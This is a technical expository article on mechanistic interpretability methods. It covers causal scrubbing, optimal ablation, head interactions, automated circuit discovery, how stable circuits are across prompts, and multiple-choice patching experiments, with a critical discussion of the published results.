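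A false hypothesis can still get a perfect score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) describes a program that adds a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores this last number, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Change to the last number | Share of cases | Error |
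|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100%. Looking at the errors on individual inputs would expose this cancellation, which is more likely when the model makes many errors to begin with. But in the same post's test of a program that added four digits without errors, hypotheses with more wrong steps got worse scores.

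Redwood Research points out other limits of causal scrubbing. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It may also overrate a hypothesis that ignores components working against the correct answer, such as the negative name movers. In the worst case, the computation it requires grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

The intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote in a comment that they did not know what the percentages meant. They would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but none of the scores was that high. Co-author Buck Shlegeris later wrote that the team gave up interpretability research partly because of these results. He now favours judging such work by whether it helps with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that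 researchers had since used causal scrubbing with some success on very small models.

### Optimal ablation

Resampling can supply a wrong answer from the other input. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced the whole model's values with averages, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those values pointed to that other sport. The circuit by itself also scored 0% in this second test, but that is little evidence about whether it carries the right sport, since the replaced parts were all supplying the wrong one.

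Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information that the component normally carries. Their method, optimal ablation, tries to measure only deletion. It replaces the component's value with a constant, chosen so that the altered model's predictions stay as close as possible to the original ones:

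$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the model's normal output on prompt *x*, *M*(*x*; *a*) is its output with the component set to *a*, and the loss measures the difference between them. Li and Janson start with *a* at the component's average value and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the loss.

The constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one. The best constant also does no more damage than any other replacement that is independent of the prompt. A random replacement's expected damage is an average of the damage from each possible value, and the best value cannot be worse than that average. Zero, mean and resample ablation delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the best constant's to spoofing.

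They compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task:

| Replacement value | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of damage from this method (median) | Rank correlation with matched ABC prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average over task prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from another task prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average over ABC prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
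| Value from a matched ABC prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson use "resample" only for values from another task prompt, whereas Miller and colleagues use it for values from ABC prompts. Another task prompt has its own correct answer, so it can mislead the model in the same way as the athlete from a different sport. A matched ABC prompt changes only the names, and for single components it does only slightly more damage than the optimal constant. This supports using closely matched inputs where they exist, although the gap may be small partly because the matched prompt shares words with the original and so removes less information.

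The gap is wider when most of the model is replaced. Among circuits of 1,000 connections, the best that Li and Janson found using optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best using matched ABC prompts, 62% lower than the best using mean ablation, and 88% lower than the best using values from other task prompts.

Li and Janson also compared Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit with circuits optimised by an algorithm. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built one's. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections had a loss 84–85% lower. They take this as evidence for optimal ablation, since careful manual work should have found most of the important components. The argument is somewhat circular, because it chooses a test for the hand-built circuit by assuming that the circuit is good.

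The low losses may also partly reflect the method's flexibility. Li and Janson train the constants for all the excluded components together, so one constant could make up for what another component no longer supplies. The constants need not resemble values that any real prompt produces. They can also carry information that all the task's prompts share, such as that a name comes next, so the circuit can omit the mechanism that recognises the task, as it can when the replacement is an average over ABC prompts.

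Optimal ablation can also replace the Gaussian noise in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a trained constant in GPT-2 XL, then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% for noise. The peak is higher partly because they trained the constant to make restoring those layers as effective as possible. That training cannot explain the lower recovery elsewhere, which is better evidence that the method separates important layers from unimportant ones.

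### Removing groups of heads

One would expect replacing all of a model's attention heads to do at least as much harm as replacing only the heads in the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the opposite on the indirect-object task. They replaced groups of heads in GPT-2 small with their values from ABC prompts, at every position, and measured the average fall in logit difference over 1,000 pairs of prompts:

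| The 26 circuit heads | The other 118 heads | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0 |
| Clean | Replaced | 1.44 |
| Replaced | Clean | 4.75 |
| Replaced | Replaced | 3.68 |

On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, replacing all 144 heads did less harm than replacing the circuit alone, so a few unusual prompts do not explain the result. Shi and colleagues (2024) had observed something similar when replacing connections instead of heads.

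The effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. If it is, replacing these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they were shifting the output towards the correct name. If the circuit has already been replaced, replacing them raises the logit difference by about 1.08, so they were shifting the output towards the wrong name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between these two effects, here −2.52, the cross-interaction.

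If the clean logit difference is close to the usual 3.56, replacing only the circuit brings it to about −1.2, so the repeated name gets the higher logit. Replacing every head brings it to about −0.1, so the two names get almost equal logits. Only attention can move the names to the last word, so once all the heads have ABC values, hardly anything there favours either "Mary" or "John". By the same estimate, the circuit alone keeps about 60% of the logit difference, well below the published 87%. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that both resampling and ignoring token positions lower the score.

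Heads inside the circuit also interact. The separate noising effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for the 26 heads add up to 5.66, but replacing all 26 together lowers the logit difference by only 4.75. Some of these effects overlap because one head depends on another. Replacing an S-inhibition head lowers the logit difference less if one of the nine earlier heads that supply its signal is already corrupted. This holds for all 36 such pairs. The largest interaction, −0.503, is between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5.

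Other interactions have the opposite sign. Replacing head 8.6 halves the harm done by each negative name mover, from 1.25 to 0.62 for head 10.7 and from 0.83 to 0.41 for head 11.10. The negative name movers probably also rely on the S-inhibition heads to direct their attention to "Mary". Replacing one head at a time cannot reveal these interactions, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads, not counting larger groups.

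The replacement value does not always change the conclusion. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interaction of all six pairs of the first four MLPs in the greater-than circuit twice, once with averages over the 01 prompts and once with values from individual 01 prompts. Every pair's interaction had the same sign in both measurements, and for most pairs the size was similar too.

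## Sequence copying: whether new prompts give the same circuit

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test and still depend on the prompts used to find it. If a second set of prompts gives different connections, the model may be solving the task in a different way, or the search may have selected different connections that do the same job. Distinguishing these explanations requires finding many circuits for the same task, so researchers use automated searches.

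### Searching for connections automatically

ACDC, one of the algorithms that Miller and colleagues retested, tests one connection at a time by replacing what the connection carries with the value from the corrupted input. It then measures how far the output has moved from the intact model's, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. ACDC removes connection *e* from the current circuit *C* if the removal adds less than a threshold τ to this divergence:

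$$\text{KL}(\text{full model},\, C \text{ without } e) - \text{KL}(\text{full model},\, C) < \tau$$

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely. Removed connections stay removed, so the final circuit can depend on the order in which connections are tested, as in Chen and colleagues' OR circuits.

ACDC needs at least one run per connection, and even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of connections. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient, which measures how fast the score *Y* changes when an internal value *a* changes slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all connections at once. The estimated effect of noising a connection is the change in its value times the gradient:

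$$\Delta Y \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \times \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}$$

The researcher then keeps the connections with the largest estimates, positive or negative.

### When the gradient estimate fails

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect from a gradient, which describes very small changes, so it can miss the effect of a large one. Suppose a value is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the score stays at 1 until the value falls below 0.5, then drops linearly to 0. Noising lowers the score by 1, but the gradient at the clean input is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

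A common variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several evenly spaced steps between the two inputs. In this example the average is 1, which gives the right answer. But Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, prove that EAP-IG can still rank two connections in the wrong order. In their counterexample, the input moves in three equal steps, but the value on the first connection does not:

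| Step | Change in the value | Gradient | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

This connection changes the score by 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the value, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets 10/9. A second connection changes the score by 1 and receives an estimate of 1, so EAP-IG ranks it lower although it matters more. (Wu and colleagues print both estimates three times too large, which leaves the order the same.)

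Their own method, CEAP, multiplies the change and the gradient within each step before adding the results, which gives the correct 2/3. Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and used each method to search for a circuit on each sample separately. They tested four models on subject-verb agreement, indirect objects and greater-than. The four CEAP circuits agreed with one another at least as well as the four EAP-IG circuits did, and often better, but they were not consistently more faithful. Replacing the connections outside a circuit puts the model in states that neither method's steps pass through, so a more accurate estimate does not guarantee a more faithful circuit.

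### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether the circuit for a fixed task changes when only the words change. The model has to copy from an earlier sequence, so given "A B C D ... A B C" it should answer "D". Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again.

The study used five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Their training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each word occurs in it. They sorted words into four frequency bands of 703 lowercase words each, matched for word length, and drew all the words in a prompt from one band. A control set mixed the bands and sampled words in proportion to their frequency. For each model, they ran ACDC on three independently generated batches of prompts from each band and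 from the control set, which gave 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

To make the corrupted prompt, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the five repeated words with random words from the same band and changed nothing else. The corrupted prompt still contains the target, but nothing indicates that the target should come next. Like the ABC prompts, it therefore has no correct answer.

This choice limits what the search can find. Copying usually relies on previous token heads and induction heads, which also appear in the indirect-object circuit. A previous token head contributes at the target, before the two prompts differ, so replacing its output there changes nothing. Previous token heads still appeared often in the shared part of the circuits, perhaps because they also help process the repeated words.

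### Different connections, similar accuracy

To compare two circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues divided the number of connections they share by the number found in either one. By this measure, two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. The researchers also looked at the strict core, the connections that ACDC selected for all five sets of prompts:

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy of the strict core as a share of the full circuit's |
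|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Circuits from different bands overlap less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. But the difference is small compared with the variation within a band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Someone who ran the search once per band could easily mistake this variation for an effect of word frequency.

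The bands don't each need their own connections, even though the strict core had low accuracy. In the four larger models, adding the connections that ACDC had selected for at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit. The 70M model is harder to assess because it answered only 30–67% of the prompts correctly even when intact.

The circuits also worked on one another's prompts. In the 1.4B model, a circuit's accuracy was 88% on prompts from its own band and 86% on prompts from other bands. In the other models, the difference was 2 to 3 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that adding "band-specific" connections to the strict core helps other bands 81–97% as much as their own. The gains on the circuit's own band equal the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so this test seems to have added all of the circuit's connections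 outside the core, not only those unique to one band. If so, it is the accuracy comparison in another form.

How well circuits transferred depended on the direction. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare ones. The researchers attribute the difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words kept more connections, including most of those in the smaller circuits. In their smaller study of subject-verb agreement, circuits also transferred well between bands. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger there, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common words to rare ones.

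Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the small remaining advantage on a circuit's own band to resample ablation, because the advantage disappeared with zero ablation and was not statistically significant with mean ablation. Neither result is strong evidence for this. With zero ablation, the circuits of the three largest models could hardly do the task, so an advantage could not have shown up. With mean ablation, the measured advantage in those models was 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with 2 to 3 with resample ablation, but the measurements were noisier.

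They also copied the residual stream at the last word from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and just as often across bands as within one. But these results are for the layer where patching worked best, which was at or near the end of the network, where the state at the last word almost completely determines the output. The test therefore shows that the models represent the finished answer the same way for all bands, but it doesn't show that they compute it the same way.

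### Scoring whole components

ACDC may select one of a head's outgoing connections and reject the rest. Scoring by connection then keeps only the selected connection clean, while scoring by source component keeps all of the head's outgoing connections clean, including the rejected ones.

Scoring by source component raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 in the 1.4B model, where the score by connection was only about 12%. The strict core contains nearly all the necessary components but lacks many of their connections, and scoring by source component restores them. Only an incomplete circuit can improve this much, and the full circuits of the four larger models already scored 88–96% by connection.

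Source-level scoring gives two circuits with the same components the same score, whichever connections they contain, so it could hide a real difference between them as well as an accidental one. It does not always give higher scores, however. In Miller and colleagues' tests, the indirect-object circuit scored higher when scored by connection.

### A task with two known routes

If circuits transfer well in every experiment, the test may be unable to detect different mechanisms. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Under one cue, the model has to copy from earlier in the prompt, and under the other it has to ignore the earlier words and answer from a table memorised during training. The corrupted input keeps the cue and changes the remaining words, which removes the information that either rule needs.

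Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads from layers 1 to 3 damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs from the same layers did the reverse. These tests, done before running ACDC, showed that the six models used different components for the two rules.

The search found the difference in all six. Repeated circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone, and the connections that one rule needed gave no benefit on the other. The frequency study is therefore unlikely to have missed a difference as large as that between attention and MLPs. This result gives less assurance about subtler differences, such as two routes through the same heads in a model trained on ordinary text.

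The study could also have missed differences between token positions. ACDC kept or removed each connection at all positions at once, so two bands could use the same connection at different positions and still appear to share a circuit. The researchers estimated at which positions the shared connections matter, and found that these estimates differed slightly more between bands than between repeated batches.

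Word frequency does affect how late the models' predictions settle. The researchers converted the residual stream into word probabilities after each layer and found that predictions settled 78–90% of the way through the network for rare words, compared with 61–72% for common ones. The timing was nearly the same in the circuits.

### Resampled and reworded prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first measured the exact effect of each individual connection in GPT-2 small on every prompt, before any circuit search. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and with attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, it was often larger than the mean. The effects themselves therefore vary from prompt to prompt, and the gradient estimate adds more variation.

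They then searched for circuits with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They changed the prompts in three ways: by resampling the original dataset with replacement, generating new datasets, and rewording the prompts. Their average overlaps are 0.561 for resampling, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for rewording. But they did not reword the subject-verb prompts. These are the averages over the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three experiments:

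| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same dataset | 0.43 | 38% |
| Generate a new dataset | 0.75 | 16% |
| Reword the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Reusing the same prompts should change a circuit less than writing new ones, so the opposite result probably reflects some other difference between the experiments. On indirect objects, the resampled Llama-3.2-1B circuits were much worse to begin with, disagreeing with the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Some circuits were also tiny. For the instruction-tuned Llama on this task, different versions of the search found between 3 and 12 connections. If two circuits have seven connections each and differ in just one, their overlap falls to 0.75. Resampling does not always change the result, since GPT-2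 small gave exactly the same subject-verb circuit every time.

The circuit also depends on the search settings. In one comparison on the greater-than task, Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined scores across prompts and whether they used corrupted values or averages as replacements. The two resulting circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they disagreed with the full model at similar rates, on 20% and 19% of prompts. The circuits may be equally good, or the test may be so easy that very different circuits get similar scores. Scoring an empty circuit would help distinguish these explanations.

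Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. None of the Pythia models would have reached 0.8 within a frequency band, even though circuits from one batch worked almost perfectly on another batch from the same band. So a low overlap is a reason to distrust the list of connections, but not necessarily the circuit's performance.

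### How the size of the corruption affects the circuit

In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues made the corrupted inputs by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings, at nine levels from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a noise level of around 0.2.

They conclude that the size of the corruption helps to define the circuit. This is plausible, since a component that responds to a small disturbance may not be the one that matters when the subject becomes unrecognisable. Meng and colleagues also found hardly any effects to trace with weaker noise. But the peak at 0.2 reflects how reproducible circuits are within each noise level. Showing that weak and strong noise lead to different circuits would require checking that circuits from the two levels differ more than repeated circuits from the same level.

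Gradient estimates are most accurate for small changes, so a stronger corruption can change which circuit is found because it makes the estimates worse, even if the same components matter. Running ACDC or exact patching at a few noise levels would separate this error from real changes in which components matter.

### One task, several mechanisms

Wu and colleagues found a much larger effect of wording when they searched for a circuit for each prompt separately. They applied CEAP to GPT-2 small on 1,000 subject-verb prompts written in many sentence patterns. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no shared connections between them. This is compatible with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after rewording, because that study averaged over whole datasets and reworded only the other two tasks.

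Wu and colleagues also tried one prompt's circuit on another prompt:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
| Corrupted | "The senator likes to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parents" |
| Score of the full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Score with its own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Score with the other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

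The score is the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. The first circuit fails on the second prompt, with a negative score. Wu and colleagues say that it pushes the model in the wrong direction, but the score doesn't establish that. A circuit that carries no useful information leaves the output as it was on the corrupted prompt, which calls for a plural verb and so should already have a negative score. The second circuit mostly worked on the first prompt, so the evidence from this pair of prompts is mixed.

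The two prompts also require different things of the model. In the first, the grammatical number of "senators" has to reach the end of the sentence from several words back. In the second, the verb agrees with "parent", the last word, so attention does not have to move its number. Finlayson and colleagues had already found different patterns in GPT-2 for subjects next to the verb and subjects further away. "Subject-verb agreement" may therefore cover at least two mechanisms, but the corrupted word also changes position between the prompts, which could account for much of the difference between the circuits.

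Other work suggests this is not limited to agreement. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study by Franco and colleagues (2026) that traced circuits for individual indirect-object prompts without patching. The study found that the circuits form families by sentence pattern. The same name mover head could carry different signals in different patterns, so two prompts that share a component do not necessarily use the same computation.

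Wu and colleagues argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can express a task in endless ways. They also tested whether sparse models, which are trained to have mostly zero weights, use one circuit for more patterns. On a task of closing quotation marks in code, the average overlap between the circuits for different patterns was 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a sparse model with similar performance. Making the weights still sparser raised this overlap somewhat, but it also raised the overlap between circuits for different tasks, so it is not clear that the patterns came to share one mechanism.

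A circuit can also recur across prompts without being specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with 1,000 prompts per task. They used EAP-IG to select the top 10% of heads and MLPs for each prompt, then built a task circuit from the components selected for at least half the prompts. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit. But on average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

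Individual MLP neurons gave the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, but the task circuit covered only 3.9% of a single prompt's circuit. So whether a task appears to have one circuit or many depends partly on the size of the components. Li and Subramani's result also means that good transfer is not enough to show a shared mechanism, since two circuits may work equally well because both contain components the model needs for almost anything.

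### Telling the explanations apart

A circuit can change with the prompts for three reasons. The search may have used too few prompts to estimate the effects reliably, several circuits may work equally well, or the model may use a different mechanism. More than one of these can be true at once, but each predicts different results:

| Explanation | Repeat the search on the same kind of prompt | Use many more prompts | Test the circuit on the other kind of prompt |
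|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Circuit changes about as much | Circuits become more alike | Works about as well |
| Several equally good circuits | Circuit may change about as much | Circuits can remain different | Works about as well |
| Change of mechanism | Circuit changes less | Circuits remain different | Works clearly worse |

The transfer test in the last column is the one that identifies a change of mechanism. It should use new prompts of both kinds, score by connection, and include a circuit from an unrelated task to show how much of the score comes from general-purpose components. If transfer fails, the circuit may just be too small, as with the common-word circuits in Pythia-1.4B, so the test is worth repeating with larger circuits. Removing the suspected components from the full model, as in the two-rule experiment, gives evidence that does not depend on the search.

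Testing for transfer cannot show whether circuits differ because of sampling error or because several circuits are equally good. To find out, the researcher has to increase the number of prompts and see whether the circuits converge. If the circuits still differ and still transfer, the search is choosing among alternatives. Méloux and colleagues do not treat the instability they measured as proof that several circuits are equally valid, because some of it could come from small samples or inaccurate estimates.

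The frequency-band results fit a mixture of the first two explanations. Circuits changed almost as much within a band as between bands, and they transferred well. But the alternatives do not seem to be complete, independent routes. When Bayat Makou and colleagues corrupted a circuit's connections and left the rest of the model clean, accuracy fell to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others. If the model had a second complete route outside the circuit, it should still have answered some of the prompts correctly.

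A change of mechanism is more plausible for reworded subject-verb prompts, because the circuits form two distinct groups, but one failed transfer between two prompts is not enough to confirm it. A better test would be to find several circuits for each sentence pattern, score them all on new prompts from every pattern, and compare patterns in which the corrupted word is equally far from the verb.

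## Multiple-choice questions: several corrupted versions of one prompt

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the internal state that leads to that answer could encode the correct option's content, its position in the list, or its letter. The letters in an ordinary question run in order, so the second option is always B. Moving the correct option therefore changes both its position and its letter, and patching between the original and reordered prompts cannot show which of the two a state encodes.

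Several corrupted versions of one prompt can show whether a state holds the answer's content, position or letter. For example, the clean prompt could be "A box is brown. What colour is a box?" with the options A. grey, B. brown, C. white and D. black. Suppose a researcher copies a state from a corrupted version into the clean run, and the rest of the model uses it to choose among the clean options. The last three columns give the expected answer for each possibility.

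| What changes | Corrupted options | Correct answer there | Content | Position | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content (the box is black) | A. grey, B. black, C. white, D. brown | B | D | B | B |
| Position | A. grey, C. white, B. brown, D. black | B | B | C | B |
| Letter | B. grey, A. brown, C. white, D. black | A | B | B | A |
| Position and letter, usual order | A. grey, B. white, C. brown, D. black | C | B | C | C |
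| Position and letter, unusual order | B. grey, C. white, A. brown, D. black | A | B | C | A |
| All three (the box is black) | B. grey, C. white, A. black, D. brown | A | D | C | A |

With the letters in their usual order, the hypotheses that the state holds the answer's position and that it holds the answer's letter predict the same answer. The unusual order makes their predictions differ, but an answer of B could still mean either that the state holds the content or that the patch did nothing. When position, letter and content all change, each hypothesis predicts a different letter, and the answer stays B only if the patch has no effect. A state may also hold more than one kind of information, and the versions that change a single factor show whether each kind has an effect by itself.

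### How the benchmark builds its versions

In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues give every colour question nine corrupted versions. For example, one question states that salmon meat is pink and lists pink as option D. Its corrupted versions replace the noun or the colour, move the correct option, replace the option letters with numbers or with random letters such as E, Z, F and L, or combine two of these changes. Science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) get only the versions that change positions or labels, because their wording varies too much for simple word swaps.

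Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that the model first works out the position of the correct option and then looks up the label there. Their most informative corrupted version moves the correct option and uses random letters as labels. In the salmon example, the correct option in the corrupted prompt is third and is labeled F. Patching in a state that holds the position should change the clean run's answer to C, its own third label, while patching in a state that holds the finished answer should change it to F. A state that holds the word "pink" would leave the answer at D, but so would a patch with no effect, so this version does not test whether a state holds the option's content.

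They patched the residual stream at the last token and at the correct option's letter, one layer at a time. They replaced either the whole state or a subspace trained with DAS, and counted how often the output matched the prediction. These are the results for position:

| Model | Whole state: average over layers | Whole state: best layer | Trained subspace: average over layers | Trained subspace: best layer |
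|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 44% | 77% | 77% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 68% | 77% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49% | 99% | 78% | 100% |

These figures also include versions in which only the letters change. Patching a position state should not change the answer in these versions, so part of each score comes from cases where a patch that does nothing counts as a success. For the finished answer, whole-state patching reached 99% or 100% in the best layer of every model, but success is guaranteed in the last layer because the state at the last token determines the output there.

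The version that best separates position from letter is also among the hardest to answer. Gemma answered all the original colour questions correctly, but only 74% of those with a moved option and random letters. Qwen fell from 100% to 60% on the colour questions, and from 73% to 22% on the easier ARC questions, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four letters. Mueller and colleagues exclude examples on which the model fails with any of the inputs used, so their results apply only to questions that a model can answer even with unusual letters. The public test set has 50 colour questions, which leaves at most 30 for Qwen.

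### A carry that may have been a tens digit

The benchmark's addition task shows how well-matched pairs can all share one confound. The hypothesis is that some state holds the carry, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is", the answer is 91 and the carry is 1. One corrupted version uses 21 and 60, which add up to 81 with a carry of 0. Patching in that 0 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

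In Llama 3.1, patches to the middle layers at the last token seemed to confirm this. But patching a state that holds the tens digit of the result, here an 8, would also change 91 to 81. Randomly chosen numbers can distinguish the two hypotheses. For example, 42 and 29 add up to 71 and also carry a 1, so patching the carry should leave the answer at 91, while patching the tens digit should give 71. The carry hypothesis failed completely on random pairs, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that the first result probably came from the tens digit. They do not rule out that the model stores the carry in a non-linear form, which a trained subspace might not isolate.

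### Finding components and finding variables

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has two separate tasks. In the circuit track, researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of each. One score is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards including connections that help the model prefer the correct answer. The other is the distance between the curve and the full model's level, which also penalises leaving out connections that work against the correct answer. A circuit can do well on both scores even if nobody knows whether it carries a position or a letter.

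The variable track tests that kind of claim. Researchers submit a site, a way of transforming its state, and the part of the transformed state that supposedly holds the variable. The score is usually the share of patches that produce the output the hypothesis predicts.

The two tracks also use different corrupted inputs. For indirect objects, the circuit track uses an ABC version of the prompt, and the variable track uses prompts that exchange or reorder the names. Mueller and colleagues' ABC version changes only the last name, as in "Nick and John ... Bob", whereas Wang and colleagues' ABC prompts replace all three names. Results from the two kinds of ABC prompt are therefore not directly comparable.

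On the colour questions, the circuits that EAP-IG found in Gemma 2 had a distance of 0.06 from the full model, compared with 0.68 for random circuits. In Qwen, measuring the effect of each connection exactly by patching it gave a distance of 0.36, much worse than the 0.08 from EAP-IG, which estimates these effects from gradients. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for exact patching, which is slower, and that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. Searches that used corrupted inputs as replacements did better than searches that used averages or optimal constants, but the evaluation also used corrupted inputs, which favours those searches.

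The BlackboxNLP workshop turned the benchmark into a public competition in 2025. As Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team averaged the importance scores from four methods. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, its area score was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact patching. Another team resampled the training prompts and dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign. Its circuits matched or beat the baselines on most tasks, but on colour questions in Llama 3.1 their distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching.

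No method scored best on every task, and the small gains are uncertain. Arad and colleagues ran the new methods on the benchmark's private test set, but the baseline scores they print match those Mueller and colleagues report for the public test set. Some of the differences between the new methods and the baselines may therefore come from the test questions.

Only one team entered the variable track, with two non-linear extensions of DAS. In Llama 3.1, one of them raised the average score for position from 77% to 81%. The other scored 53% for the carry, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough transformation can compute the variable by itself. A high score would then show what the transformation can do, even if the model doesn't use the variable.

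### Choosing an option and finding its letter

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* examines when a model settles on an option and when it finds that option's letter. It tests Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 ARC questions and 100 colour questions. The colour questions refer to "this object" so that the model cannot use what it knows about a particular object, such as a banana. The paper studies the models' states at the line break after each option and at the tokens of "Answer: (", just before the model gives its letter.

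Some of the study's prompt pairs swap two option letters but not the texts, which changes only the letter of the correct answer. Others swap two texts but not the letters, which changes both the position and the letter of the correct answer. No pair changes only the position, so what the study calls the content of the winning option could be its wording or its position in the list.

The researchers trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to identify the winning option from a state. They then shuffled the letters. In the middle layers, the probe at the line break after the last option still identified the winning option's position in the list, but not its new letter. In the late layers, near the answer, the probe identified the letter but not the position. This is consistent with a model that first selects an option and later finds its letter.

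Although the probe can read the signal at the line break after the last option, patching only the part of the state that the probe uses had almost no effect on the answer there. At the opening bracket just before the answer, the effect of the same patch rose above 1. The model may still have selected an answer by the line break, because the patch alters a single position and later tokens can also attend to the separate options, whose states remain corrupted.

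Another experiment patched the line breaks after the individual options. Suppose the clean prompt has "(A) white, (B) grey" and white is correct. Swapping the texts gives "(A) grey, (B) white". The researcher can copy the clean state for white into the position for white, which matches by content, or into the position for A, which matches by letter. In each case they patched the winning option and the one it was swapped with, and measured how much of the clean answer's logit returned:

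| Model | Swapped | Correctness direction, by content | Correctness direction, by letter | Whole state, by content | Whole state, by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Letters | −0.01 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama | Texts | −0.28 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Letters | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen | Texts | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

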